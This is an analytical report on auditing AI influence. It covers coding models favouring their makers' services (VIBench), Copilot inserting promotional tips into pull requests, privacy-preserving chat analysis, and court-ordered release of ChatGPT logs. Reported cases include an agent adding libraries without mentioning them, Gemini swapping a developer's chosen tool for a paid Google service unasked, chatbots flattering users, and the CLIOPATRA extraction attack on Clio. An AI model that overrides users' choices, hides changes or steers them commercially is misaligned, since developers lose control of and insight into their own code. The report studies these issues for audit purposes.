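A coding agent influences a developer mainly through the choices it makes while it works. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for a login system. The agent may install a library that protects passwords without mentioning it in its reply, and a developer who doesn't read every change may learn about it only from a later security audit or licence check. The choice can also be commercial. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) describes how Claude Code, when told to "add a database", picks a product, installs it, sets up the connection and saves the result to the project.

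Experienced developers delegate these choices too. In Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026), a simulated beginner building a travel app with Claude Code and a simulated senior engineer using Cursor on a commercial product both ended up with the same database, Neon. Armature sells services that help software companies get picked by coding agents, so it has an interest in making the agents' influence look large.

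Some agents also come from companies that sell services to developers. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each connect to their maker's models, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents. A developer who uses Gemini CLI therefore lets a Google model choose between Google's cloud services and its competitors'.

### How VIBench measures favouritism

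In May 2026, Catal and colleagues released VIBench, a test that measures a model's tendency to choose its maker's services over comparable alternatives. They call this tendency vertical integration bias. The test has 20 scenarios, such as storing files or turning speech into text, and several companies offer a suitable service for each.

Ten of the 13 models have ties to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba or Microsoft, whose services appear in the test. OpenAI's models count as Microsoft's because Microsoft sells access to them through its Azure cloud. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, have no such tie and serve as controls. The test included no Anthropic models.

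In the first part of the test, direct generation, a model answers one prompt with one piece of code. Each scenario has four tasks, and each task comes in three forms: a plain request, a program with gaps to fill, and a request with a list of possible providers. Each model answers every prompt five times, which gives 1,200 answers per model and 15,600 in all.

In the second part, ten of the models worked as agents and built 2,000 small projects of ten files each. Four core files did the same tasks as in direct generation, two contained helper code, and four did separate jobs, such as translating text or checking it for unsafe content.

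A program then identified the provider from the libraries, web addresses and service names in the code. A file that used two providers counted as half a choice for each. Two researchers labelled 400 samples by hand and agreed on 93%. The team used these labels to improve the program and then tested it on the same samples, so its score of 397 out of 400 slightly overstates its accuracy. Recognising an Amazon library is also much easier than deciding whether an AI companion's reply is manipulative.

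The bias is a simple difference:

bias = model's selection rate for its maker − controls' average selection rate for the same company

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in 47.0% of its direct answers. The control models chose Google in an average of 28.2% of theirs (DeepSeek 32.0%, Mistral 33.7% and xAI's Grok 18.9%). The bias is the difference, 18.8 percentage points.

### Which models favoured their makers

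| Model | Company | Bias in direct generation (points) | Bias as an agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI/Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI/Microsoft | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
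| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |

Six of the ten models significantly favoured their makers in direct generation. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus showed no detectable bias, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite chose their makers' services less often than the controls did. Some of the significant effects are small in practice. Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM in 3.2% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for the controls.

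Seven of the models that worked as agents had ties to a company, and all seven favoured that company. Gemini 2.5 Flash would use Google in about 71 of 100 core files, compared with about 32 for the controls. When Catal and colleagues repeated the experiment with different agent software, the larger biases appeared again, but IBM's fell to 0.2 points and Alibaba's to −0.9, so those two may have depended on the software.

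A model's bias can rise even if it doesn't choose its maker more often. GPT-5.4 chose OpenAI or Microsoft in 27.7% of its direct answers and 26.8% of its core files as an agent. Its bias rose because the controls' rate fell from 27.2% to 19.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did choose its maker more often as an agent, in 71.4% of cases compared with 47.0% in direct answers.

Showing models a list of alternatives had mixed effects. In direct generation, the list removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias. As an agent, the same model had a bias of about 39 points with or without the list. When Nova Pro worked as an agent, the list reduced its bias from 51.0 points to 10.6.

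The order of the list strongly affected which service agents chose. In a further test on some of the models, agents chose their maker's service 67.3% of the time when it came first and 30.2% when it came last. When the researchers left it off the list, the rate fell to 0.7%, even though the prompt still allowed any provider. A company could probably prevent most of the favouritism, then, by giving its agents a list of approved services. Lulla and colleagues plan to test similar instructions in Claude Code and Codex, and to check whether a ban works better than a stated preference and whether the agents accurately report the libraries they add.

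### Choices that spread to other files

An early choice may influence the rest of a project. The first core file had an identifiable provider in 197 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's projects, and in 149 of them that provider was Google. In those 149, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in the four files that did separate jobs. The equivalent figures were 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66.1% for Nova Pro and 51.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus was 77.8%, but only nine of its projects had started with Alibaba.

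Catal and colleagues see this as a possible path to lock-in, where changing provider becomes expensive because much of the code depends on the current one. But the 90.3% figure has no baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash often chose Google anyway, so an auditor would also need to know how often the separate files used Google when the first file had not. If that rate were 85%, the first choice would be associated with a difference of only about five points. Using one provider throughout can also be good engineering, since it means one account and one bill.

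Models can also override a choice the developer has already made. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) opens with a case from one of the researchers, who had asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. Given the same request, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

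They then gave 17,014 prompts to seven models. Five of the six types of task included existing code, as when a user asks for a translation into Java or a new feature. For these tasks, they calculated a modification ratio:

modification ratio = answers that replace the original service ÷ all answers × 100%

Zhang and colleagues found that models replaced services without being asked, and that instructions designed to prevent this made it less common but did not stop it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current agents may do this at different rates.

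### Does the bias amount to steering?

A model that consistently favours its maker's services could steer developers towards them even if nobody at the company wanted it to. It is harder to establish whether the model favours those services because they belong to its maker. Models may choose Google's services because they have seen more code that uses them, because Google's documentation is clearer, or because the service suits the task better.

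A model can strongly favour a service even when its maker has no commercial motive. When Zhang and colleagues asked for speech-recognition code in the earlier study, 98.6% of the answers from DeepSeek's model used Google, although DeepSeek has no stake in Google's sales. Ong and Vikati's survey of Claude Code, which Lulla and colleagues summarise, found that one database tool, Drizzle, completely replaced another, Prisma, between two versions of the model, although Anthropic owns neither tool.

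VIBench's controls account for these explanations to the extent that they affect all models alike. If Google's storage service were better or more popular, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok should choose it more often too, and the subtraction would remove that part of the preference. The controls cannot remove advantages that apply only to the maker's own model. Google may have trained Gemini on more examples of Google services, perhaps to help its customers. Gemini would then favour those services because its training covered them best.

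Favouring the maker's services could even benefit the developer. If Gemini writes working code for Google's cloud and faulty code for Amazon's, Google is the sensible choice when Gemini writes the code, though perhaps not for a developer who could use another model. VIBench scores which provider the code uses, not whether the code works. To test whether this explains the preference, researchers could have every model write code for each task on every provider, run it and compare the failure rates.

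The results also depend on the choice of control. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias in direct generation would be 13.3 points measured against Mistral alone and 28.1 against Grok alone, so it favours Google either way. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias would range from −9.9 to +4.9, so even its direction could change. The published confidence interval for that model, −8.5 to −0.4, doesn't include this variation because it treats the three controls as fixed.

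Google's two models had opposite biases in direct generation, as did Amazon's, which is evidence against a simple policy of self-promotion. A company that had deliberately trained its models to sell its cloud would probably have got more consistent results, although it could have treated the two models differently. Hidden instructions are another possible cause. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* describes the published instructions of Claude Code and Codex as neutral and attributes the agents' choices to training data, the working environment, user settings and the influence of outside vendors. Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent or of a particular cause.

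Comparing two commercial agents without a control is even less conclusive. In Ong (2026), *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Codex recommended Statsig, a product for testing software features, in 27% of the relevant cases, while Claude Code never chose it. OpenAI had agreed to buy Statsig in September 2025. Codex may favour an OpenAI product, Claude Code may avoid one, or the two models may have learned from different data. Testing an unaffiliated agent as well would help to separate the first two explanations. Comparing OpenAI's models from before and after the purchase, with controls from the same dates, would help to test the third.

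VIBench also doesn't involve developers, who might reject a model's choice or have made the same one alone. It measures what models write when they must pick an outside service, so it doesn't show how often the bias occurs in everyday programming, where models don't always have to use one. Codex and Claude Code agreed on their first choice in seven of the 12 categories that Ong compared, and in six of those seven they wrote their own code instead of using a product.

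### Code repositories as audit evidence

Coding agents leave better evidence of their choices than AI companions or advisers do. A project's files are usually kept in a repository, which also stores its history as commits, or saved changes. A dependency file lists the outside libraries the project needs. On GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, an agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can accept or reject. These records can be public even when the conversation with the agent was private, so researchers can compare them across thousands of projects without asking anyone to donate their chats.

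In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot. They used a program to find libraries and new dependency-file entries in the lines each agent had added. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of pull requests but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. They imported 3,988 different outside libraries, far more variety than earlier studies found in models working without a project.

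In Python projects, developers merged 65.5% of the agents' pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 76.1% of all the agents' Python pull requests. This is evidence that the agents' choices affect real software, although some developers may have asked for those libraries.

The study wasn't designed to detect favouritism. Of the 200 Python pull requests that added dependencies, 22 added OpenAI's library for building agents and 21 added its general library. These totals combine all five coding agents, so they don't show whether Codex was more likely than the others to add an OpenAI product. An auditor could make that comparison with the same data, but only 1.3% of pull requests add new dependencies, so finding 200 would take about 15,400 pull requests per agent. Many of the added dependencies would be testing tools, which don't compete with any agent maker's products.

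Human programmers are another possible baseline. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, with the caveat that the two groups may have worked on different tasks. If people gave agents more cloud-related tasks, for instance, the agents would add more cloud libraries without favouring any provider. Both studies also cover only popular public repositories, those with more than 100 stars.

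The most important thing missing from this evidence is the developer's request. A commit that adds Google's storage library looks the same whether the developer asked for Google or the agent chose it. Some requests may be recorded in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which contain standing instructions for the agent and are often in the same repository. An auditor who finds "use Google Cloud" there can exclude the project. The repository does not record requests typed into the chat or suggestions that the developer deleted before saving.

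A company could fill much of this gap using its own private repositories. It could randomly assign similar tasks to agents from different makers, give them identical instructions, and count how often each agent chose each provider. Random assignment would keep differences between tasks from biasing the comparison. The company could then publish the totals without revealing its code or anyone's conversations, which would expose much less private information than sharing chat logs from an AI companion.

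### Product tips in 1.5 million pull requests

One case of promotional text has already come to light in public repositories. In March 2026, a colleague of the developer Zach Manson used Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot fixed the typo and also added a linked recommendation to the description for starting Copilot tasks through Raycast, a productivity tool. Heise's *Advertisement or tip?* reports that a search found the same recommendation in about 11,000 pull requests. The technology site Neowin found a hidden marker in the text, "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS", and counted similar tips in 1.5 million pull requests. Some of these tips promoted Microsoft's own products, such as Teams and Visual Studio.

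GitHub removed the tips after complaints. Tim Rogers, of the Copilot team, wrote that the aim had been to teach developers new ways to use the agent, and called the tips "the wrong judgement call". In a later press statement, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026), GitHub denied that the tips were advertisements and blamed a "programming logic issue". Both accounts can be true, because GitHub had intended the tips for pull requests that Copilot wrote, and they then spread to ones it had only edited. Raycast denied having any marketing partnership with Microsoft (Herter, *More than 11,000 GitHub projects affected*, 2026), so the case is confirmed as promotion but not as paid advertising.

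One surprised developer was enough to start the search because the text was public and identical everywhere. If Copilot had shown each developer a differently worded tip in a private chat, nobody outside the company could have counted them. VIBench would also have missed the tips, because it runs models in separate agent software and examines the code. These tips came from the product around the model and appeared in the description.

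Default settings can promote a maker's product without a model selecting it. When GitHub launched its Code Quality feature in July 2026, turning it on also set Copilot to review new pull requests automatically. GitHub reversed this on 7 August, after users objected that adding a reviewer should be their decision (GitHub, 2026).

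## Google's differentially private analysis and chats the provider cannot read

Many developers publish code that agents write for them, but few people would publish their chatbot conversations. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, found that 82% considered these conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated them as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls. Even so, 47% used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, 35% discussed their finances with it, and 27% sought mental health support.

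Each respondent also judged 30 scenarios in which an organisation received their chats. They found the sharing more appropriate if the organisation had told them about it, made the chats anonymous and removed identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a university researcher, an insurer or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was advertising or studying the risks of AI. An auditor can't count on a good cause to win users' approval, and safeguards may not be enough either, since the estimated rating for a typical scenario with all of them in place was only about 41 out of 100. The scenarios were hypothetical, and men, Democrats and graduates were over-represented in the sample.

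People may also change what they write when they know someone is watching. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, recalls a study in which some participants posted less on social media and expressed fewer emotions once they knew researchers were monitoring them. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) cites other research that links awareness of surveillance to self-censorship. But in *How we browse* (2021), only two of 31 people whose web browsing researchers had recorded said they had behaved differently, although people may not notice such a change. The size of the effect in chatbot conversations is uncertain.

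Self-censorship would harm both the user and the audit. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users talk to it about suicidal thoughts, and 40 of them stop when they learn that auditors read the chats. Those 40 may lose a source of help. The auditor counts 60 people instead of 100 and could mistake the drop for an improvement.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what published results can reveal about any one record. The analyst adds random noise so that the results would be almost as likely if that record were missing. Formally, an analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results,

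Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection. If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. Analysts usually allow a tiny δ, such as one in a million, for rare results that break this limit.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the data include a particular chat. If δ is zero, the published results can raise that probability to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

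| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Highest probability after seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and an analysis with a large ε may reveal much less in practice.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) explains two rules that make the definition useful. Further processing of a private result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. When an analyst runs several analyses on the same data, their ε values add up, so ε works like a budget. Two analyses at ε = 1 use 2 in total.

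### How Urania works

Urania is a Google system that applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) criticise Clio, the tool behind Anthropic's audit, for relying on language models to follow an instruction to leave out private details. A new version of a model may follow that instruction less reliably, and nobody can calculate how much might leak. The attack in *CLIOPATRA* later recovered medical details from a copy of Clio, whose automated privacy check missed them. The attack was less reliable against a version of Urania at ε = 25, but Urania's advantage shrank at ε = 50. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that outside testers could not identify any users through Clio.

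Urania's guarantee does not depend on a model's discretion:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another program represents the summary as a list of numbers.
2. A clustering program finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. It adds noise so that no single conversation can move a centre much, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and drops any group that falls below a minimum.
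4. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a list fixed in advance. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
5. A language model writes a title and description for the group from those keywords alone.

The last step uses none of the privacy budget because the model is never given a conversation. A hostile message hidden in one chat therefore cannot make the model repeat another chat.

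The guarantee covers only what Google publishes. The company still stores the conversations, and its programs still process them in full.

### What the tests of Urania establish

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats. They also built a simplified version of Clio without noise and measured how many of its topics Urania found. They then showed a language model a conversation with a summary from each system and asked which summary was better. The total ε in this table is the sum of the budgets for every step, including creating the list of keywords.

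| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topic coverage | Urania's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

Coverage was 90.7% without noise, so the noise caused most of the loss. Even the "high" setting gives a fairly weak formal guarantee, since ε = 5 allows a ratio of 148. Between the first two settings, the number of summaries fell by 11% but coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering drops certain kinds of conversation first, but they could not tell which. If it drops unusual conversations first, an auditor would miss the cases most worth finding.

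The preference scores hardly changed as coverage fell sharply, because the evaluator judged one conversation at a time and had no information about which topics had disappeared. The highest score, 70%, came from a version with a different keyword list. All the evaluators were language models, and when one scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed the chat under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

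Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular chat was in the data. They ran each system 200 times on about 100 invented conversations and included one sensitive chat about health in half of the runs. The attacker looked for the published summary that most resembled this chat. The attack's score is the probability that a run with the chat produces a closer match than a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio.

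Knop and Liu describe this as evidence of "significantly stronger protection", which overstates the result. With 100 runs of each kind, chance typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the 0.05 gap between the systems could easily be luck. The attack was weak against both. The simplified Clio also lacked Clio's instructions to remove private details and its final privacy check, so the result is limited evidence about Clio itself.

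The mathematical proof is a better reason to trust Urania, but only when ε is small. This experiment used ε = 21, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of more than a billion when one record is added or removed.

Google has since used Urania at a much stricter setting. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They did not look at any user's prompts or images. The conversations were a random sample, which may partly explain the low figure, because an outsider cannot know whether a given chat was in the sample at all. If Google had sampled one chat in 100, for example, an analysis with ε = 1.6 on the sample would have the following ε for the full set of chats:

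ln(1 + 0.01 × (e^1.6 − 1)) ≈ 0.04

The study describes what people asked for, such as portraits in the style of Rembrandt, and does not examine influence. It also had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation and published the results only as totals for groups. An auditor could use the same method to ask whether a chatbot had pressed the user to stay in the conversation.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to Urania that replaces the clustering step with a language model, which proposes topics from the noisy keyword counts and then sorts the conversations into them. In comparisons that included human raters, Calliope generally did better than Urania, whose quality fell quickly at strict settings. Calliope cost about $175 to run on a million short texts, compared with $40 for Urania.

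Calliope has a different weakness at very strict privacy settings. If no keyword remains after the noise is added, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The list may look sensible even though none of it came from the chats, and an auditor could learn about the chats only from the noisy count beside each topic.

### A pattern that affects 12 users

Suppose a chatbot advises 12 people to stop taking their prescribed medication, in one conversation each. Tucker-Ray and colleagues excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, so their rule would exclude a group of these 12 unless noise raised its count by at least 38. With the type of noise Urania uses, the chance of that is about 1% if the privacy budget for group sizes is ε = 0.1, and practically zero if it is ε = 1.

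Lowering the minimum would not solve the problem, because a word that occurs in very few chats can reveal that a particular chat is in the data. When Urania builds its keyword list from private chats, it publishes a word only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold τ:

τ = (1 ÷ ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) ÷ ((e^ε′ + 1) × δ′)], rounded up

Here ε′ and δ′ are the privacy parameters divided by the number of keywords allowed per chat. With ε = 1, δ = one in a million and five keywords per chat, the threshold is 66. A word that occurs in 12 chats has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing. A word would have to occur in 78 chats to have a 95% chance.

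The noise added for differential privacy is a much smaller obstacle to measuring a known problem than to discovering a new one. An auditor could have a model check every chat for advice to stop medication and publish only the noisy total. With a privacy budget of ε = 1 for that question, a count of 12 would be published as a number between 9 and 15 about 97% of the time. The model's mistakes would matter more than the noise. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of two million chats, it would add 200 false alarms to the 12 real cases.

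Auditors may also want to know whether two things occur together, such as flattery and a user in crisis. *SHIP* (2026) notes that existing methods for private discovery mostly examine one attribute at a time. Separate totals for flattery and crises do not show how often a user in crisis received flattery.

### One conversation or one person

Knop and Liu write that ε limits the influence of "any single user's contributions", but the proof in the Urania paper covers only the addition or removal of one conversation. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history to future work, and Cohen and colleagues do the same for Calliope. The unit of privacy in the Gemini image study is also a single conversation.

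The difference is large for heavy users. If someone has n conversations in the data, the guarantee covering all of them weakens from ε to n × ε. At ε = 0.04, a person with 200 conversations has a combined ε of 8, and the ratio rises from 1.04 to about 3,000. People whom a chatbot steers over months are likely to have many conversations, so they would have the weakest protection.

Auditors also cannot easily compare this month's groups with last month's, because Urania forms new groups each time (Razeghi, 2026, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*). A January group about loneliness may become two groups in June.

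Razeghi proposes setting the list of concepts before looking at the private data and limiting each person's total contribution. The limit makes the privacy guarantee cover everything a person contributes, but it reduces the weight of heavy users. Suppose each conversation counts as one unit, the limit is ten units per person, and 50 of someone's 200 conversations show growing dependence on the chatbot. The program scales the person's total from 200 down to ten, so those 50 conversations count as 2.5. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and reviews, but used only reviews to test the version that protects whole users. The method's performance on chats is unknown.

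To check for steering over months, an auditor could avoid this loss by asking one question about each person's full history, such as whether they became more dependent on the chatbot during the year. Each person would contribute a single yes or no, however much they had written. The privacy guarantee on the published total would cover everything a person wrote, but a program would have to link and read all of their chats.

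NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy, and warns that a vendor may promise that nobody could ever identify a person in its database. A reader of a chatbot audit should check at least the size of ε and whether the guarantee protects a conversation or a person.

### How a service can keep its provider out

Differential privacy does not stop a provider from reading the chats it stores. Encrypting chats in transit does not either, because a chatbot normally has to decrypt a message before it can reply.

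Some services therefore run the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a section of a computer's processor and memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* how a user's device can check what is running there. In a process called attestation, the hardware produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the enclave. If the fingerprint matches the expected program, the user's device can send encrypted data that only the enclave can decrypt.

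Google's Private AI Compute uses this approach to run AI models in the company's data centres. Google states that only software that has passed attestation can run on its protected machines and administrators have no access to the data being processed. But Gascón and Raykova acknowledge that researchers regularly find side channels, which are ways to infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory use, and expect more to be found.

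The alternative is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. The provider then can't search the chats for cases where the model flatters a user into a delusion, unless the app sends it a copy.

### Which audits remain possible

A provider can still count patterns in data that its staff cannot read. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how Google does this for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises recordings:

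1. The phone of a user who has agreed to help improve the app encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it.
2. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs.
3. Inside the enclave, a language model answers a set question, such as what the transcript is about.
4. Another program adds up the answers and adds noise, and only the totals leave the enclave.

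The published example has ε = 1 for each user, a stronger form of protection than Urania's guarantee for each conversation. Google has released the code, so outsiders can check what the programs do. A similar system for a companion app could detect whether the companion had tried to stop the user from leaving.

Such a system would be harder to apply to subtle influence. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, show that in 2026 Google's enclaves ran a model with four billion parameters on ordinary processors, in batches of up to about 100,000 texts. A model that small can probably sort recordings by topic, but it may not reliably recognise manipulation. Nobody can open the flagged chats to count the mistakes, so the auditor would have to estimate precision and recall from donated or invented conversations, which may differ from the sealed ones.

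Checks can also run on the user's device, as with Android's SafetyCore, which helps apps detect unwanted content on the phone. Gascón and Raykova describe a way to measure how well its classifiers work without collecting that content. Each phone sends one encrypted message, which the server can combine with others but cannot read. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total. The contents of each message therefore stay secret even if an attacker breaks into the sealed hardware.

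A companion app could use this design to look for steering over months. The phone already holds the user's full history, so it could analyse that history locally and send a single answer at the end, such as whether the companion's replies to goodbyes had become more insistent. The total ε for each user would then be 1, whereas weekly reports at ε = 1 would bring it to 26 after half a year. With 100,000 phones, noise of one or two would hardly affect the result. The phone could also use the same check to warn the user directly, without sending anything.

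A provider that designed such a check would decide what counted as a problem, and might define it narrowly. Outsiders would need to see the classifier and test it on their own examples. They would also need to know how many users had agreed to take part because, as with data donation, those who declined might differ from those who agreed.

Data donation still works if the app lets users save their chats, because sealed hardware stops the provider, but not the user, from reading them. Allan Brooks could have shared his transcript even if OpenAI had never been able to read it.

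Testers can also still use simulated users, and attestation could make their tests more reliable. A tester could detect that a provider had changed a model without renaming it, as long as the fingerprint covered the model and its hidden instructions. For a model that runs on the user's device, the tester can often run an identical copy, but cannot know how users have modified their own copies, what instructions they have added or what the model has stored about them.

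### The case for leaving such chats unobserved

Saha argues that chatbots are valuable partly because they offer "a space to think aloud, reflect, and seek comfort without being seen". He cites research linking sharing private thoughts to better mental health and stronger relationships. People who suspect someone is recording or studying their words may become guarded, and some may stop expressing themselves honestly altogether. He therefore favours AI that runs locally, stores data securely and stays disconnected from the cloud, and he wants people to have ways to remain unobserved.

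On this view, even a well-meaning auditor does harm, because the user changes what she writes as soon as she feels watched. The survey by Tran and colleagues offers some support for this, because respondents were no more comfortable with university researchers than with insurers. Totals protected by differential privacy might not reassure her either, if she does not understand the guarantee or doubts that the company applies it.

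If a provider cannot read the chats, nobody may notice when a private conversation goes wrong. Its staff cannot review the conversation and alert a relative, as OpenAI now does in some cases of self-harm. A check on the device could still suggest a break or a helpline, but that would be less useful to someone like Brooks, who trusted the chatbot's reassurances.

The argument for leaving chats unobserved is strongest when people run a model they chose on their own computer and no company profits from what it recommends. It is weaker for a companion app whose provider cannot read the chats but earns more the longer users stay, because the same privacy protection also hides the company's conduct from outsiders. Such a company could publish its model's instructions and allow tests with simulated users without exposing any user's chats.

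## Stored chats in court: the New York Times order and the Character.AI bankruptcy

Auditing a conversation after it has gone wrong requires a stored log, but that log can also reach people the user never expected to read it. This happened twice on a large scale in 2025 and 2026, when a court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to lawyers in a copyright case and the bankrupt company behind Character.AI put its users' chat histories up for sale.

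### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and other news organisations are suing OpenAI in a federal court in New York. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), they asked for users' chats to see how people use ChatGPT to produce text that they say infringes their copyright. In July 2025 they wanted 120 million conversations, but they accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* puts this at 0.5% of the logs OpenAI had preserved, which implies about 4 billion in total. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the total as "tens of billions", so the true share may be much smaller.

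OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those involving the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. On 2 December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI argued that handing over the chats would invade users' privacy. Wang found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction to 20 million chats, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties use evidence in the case. Stein agreed that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Particle.news' *Judge Reaffirms Order Requiring OpenAI to Produce 20 Million De‑Identified ChatGPT Logs* reports that only lawyers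 may read the chats and that OpenAI had seven days to deliver them after removing identifying details.

Wang wanted the whole sample because even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. A whole sample also has a statistical advantage. If OpenAI had handed over only the results of its own search, the publishers could not have estimated what share of the relevant chats that search had found.

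Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users, and doubts that anonymisation protects them. It assumes that the 20 million chats came from 20 million people, although some users may have contributed several. Its doubt about anonymisation is better founded. Zaman and Hoque's classifier flagged clinical identifiers in some chats that had already been redacted. If identifiers survived at the same rate in OpenAI's sample, about 70,000 conversations would still contain them, although the classifier may have overcounted and OpenAI's method may be more thorough.

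After Stein's ruling, the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and hiding tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the protection of its users, as 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports. A company can therefore face privacy complaints if it keeps chats and complaints about lost evidence if it deletes them. In early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) describes the arguments.

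### Could the sample serve an audit of influence?

The sample is large enough to find fairly rare problems, with about 13 times as many conversations as Anthropic's study of Claude. If ChatGPT had the same 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential as Claude, the sample would contain about 15,200 such conversations, although the two chatbots may have quite different rates.

The sample is much less suitable for detecting gradual steering. An auditor would first need to know whether OpenAI drew the conversations at random, and from which months and types of account. If it took one conversation in 200 at random, someone with 200 conversations would have only a 26% chance of having two or more in the sample, by the same calculation as for Claude's users.

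If OpenAI also removed account numbers, nobody could tell that two conversations came from the same person, and an auditor could not contact users to ask whether they had followed the advice.

Even a perfect sample could not be used to audit AI influence. The lawyers have access to the chats to prove or disprove copyright infringement, and the protective order governs what they do with them. A lawyer who came across a delusional spiral like Allan Brooks's could not simply pass it to a psychologist or publish the number of similar cases. Relaxing these limits for a good cause would undermine the ruling, because the judges relied on them in deciding that the intrusion was acceptable.

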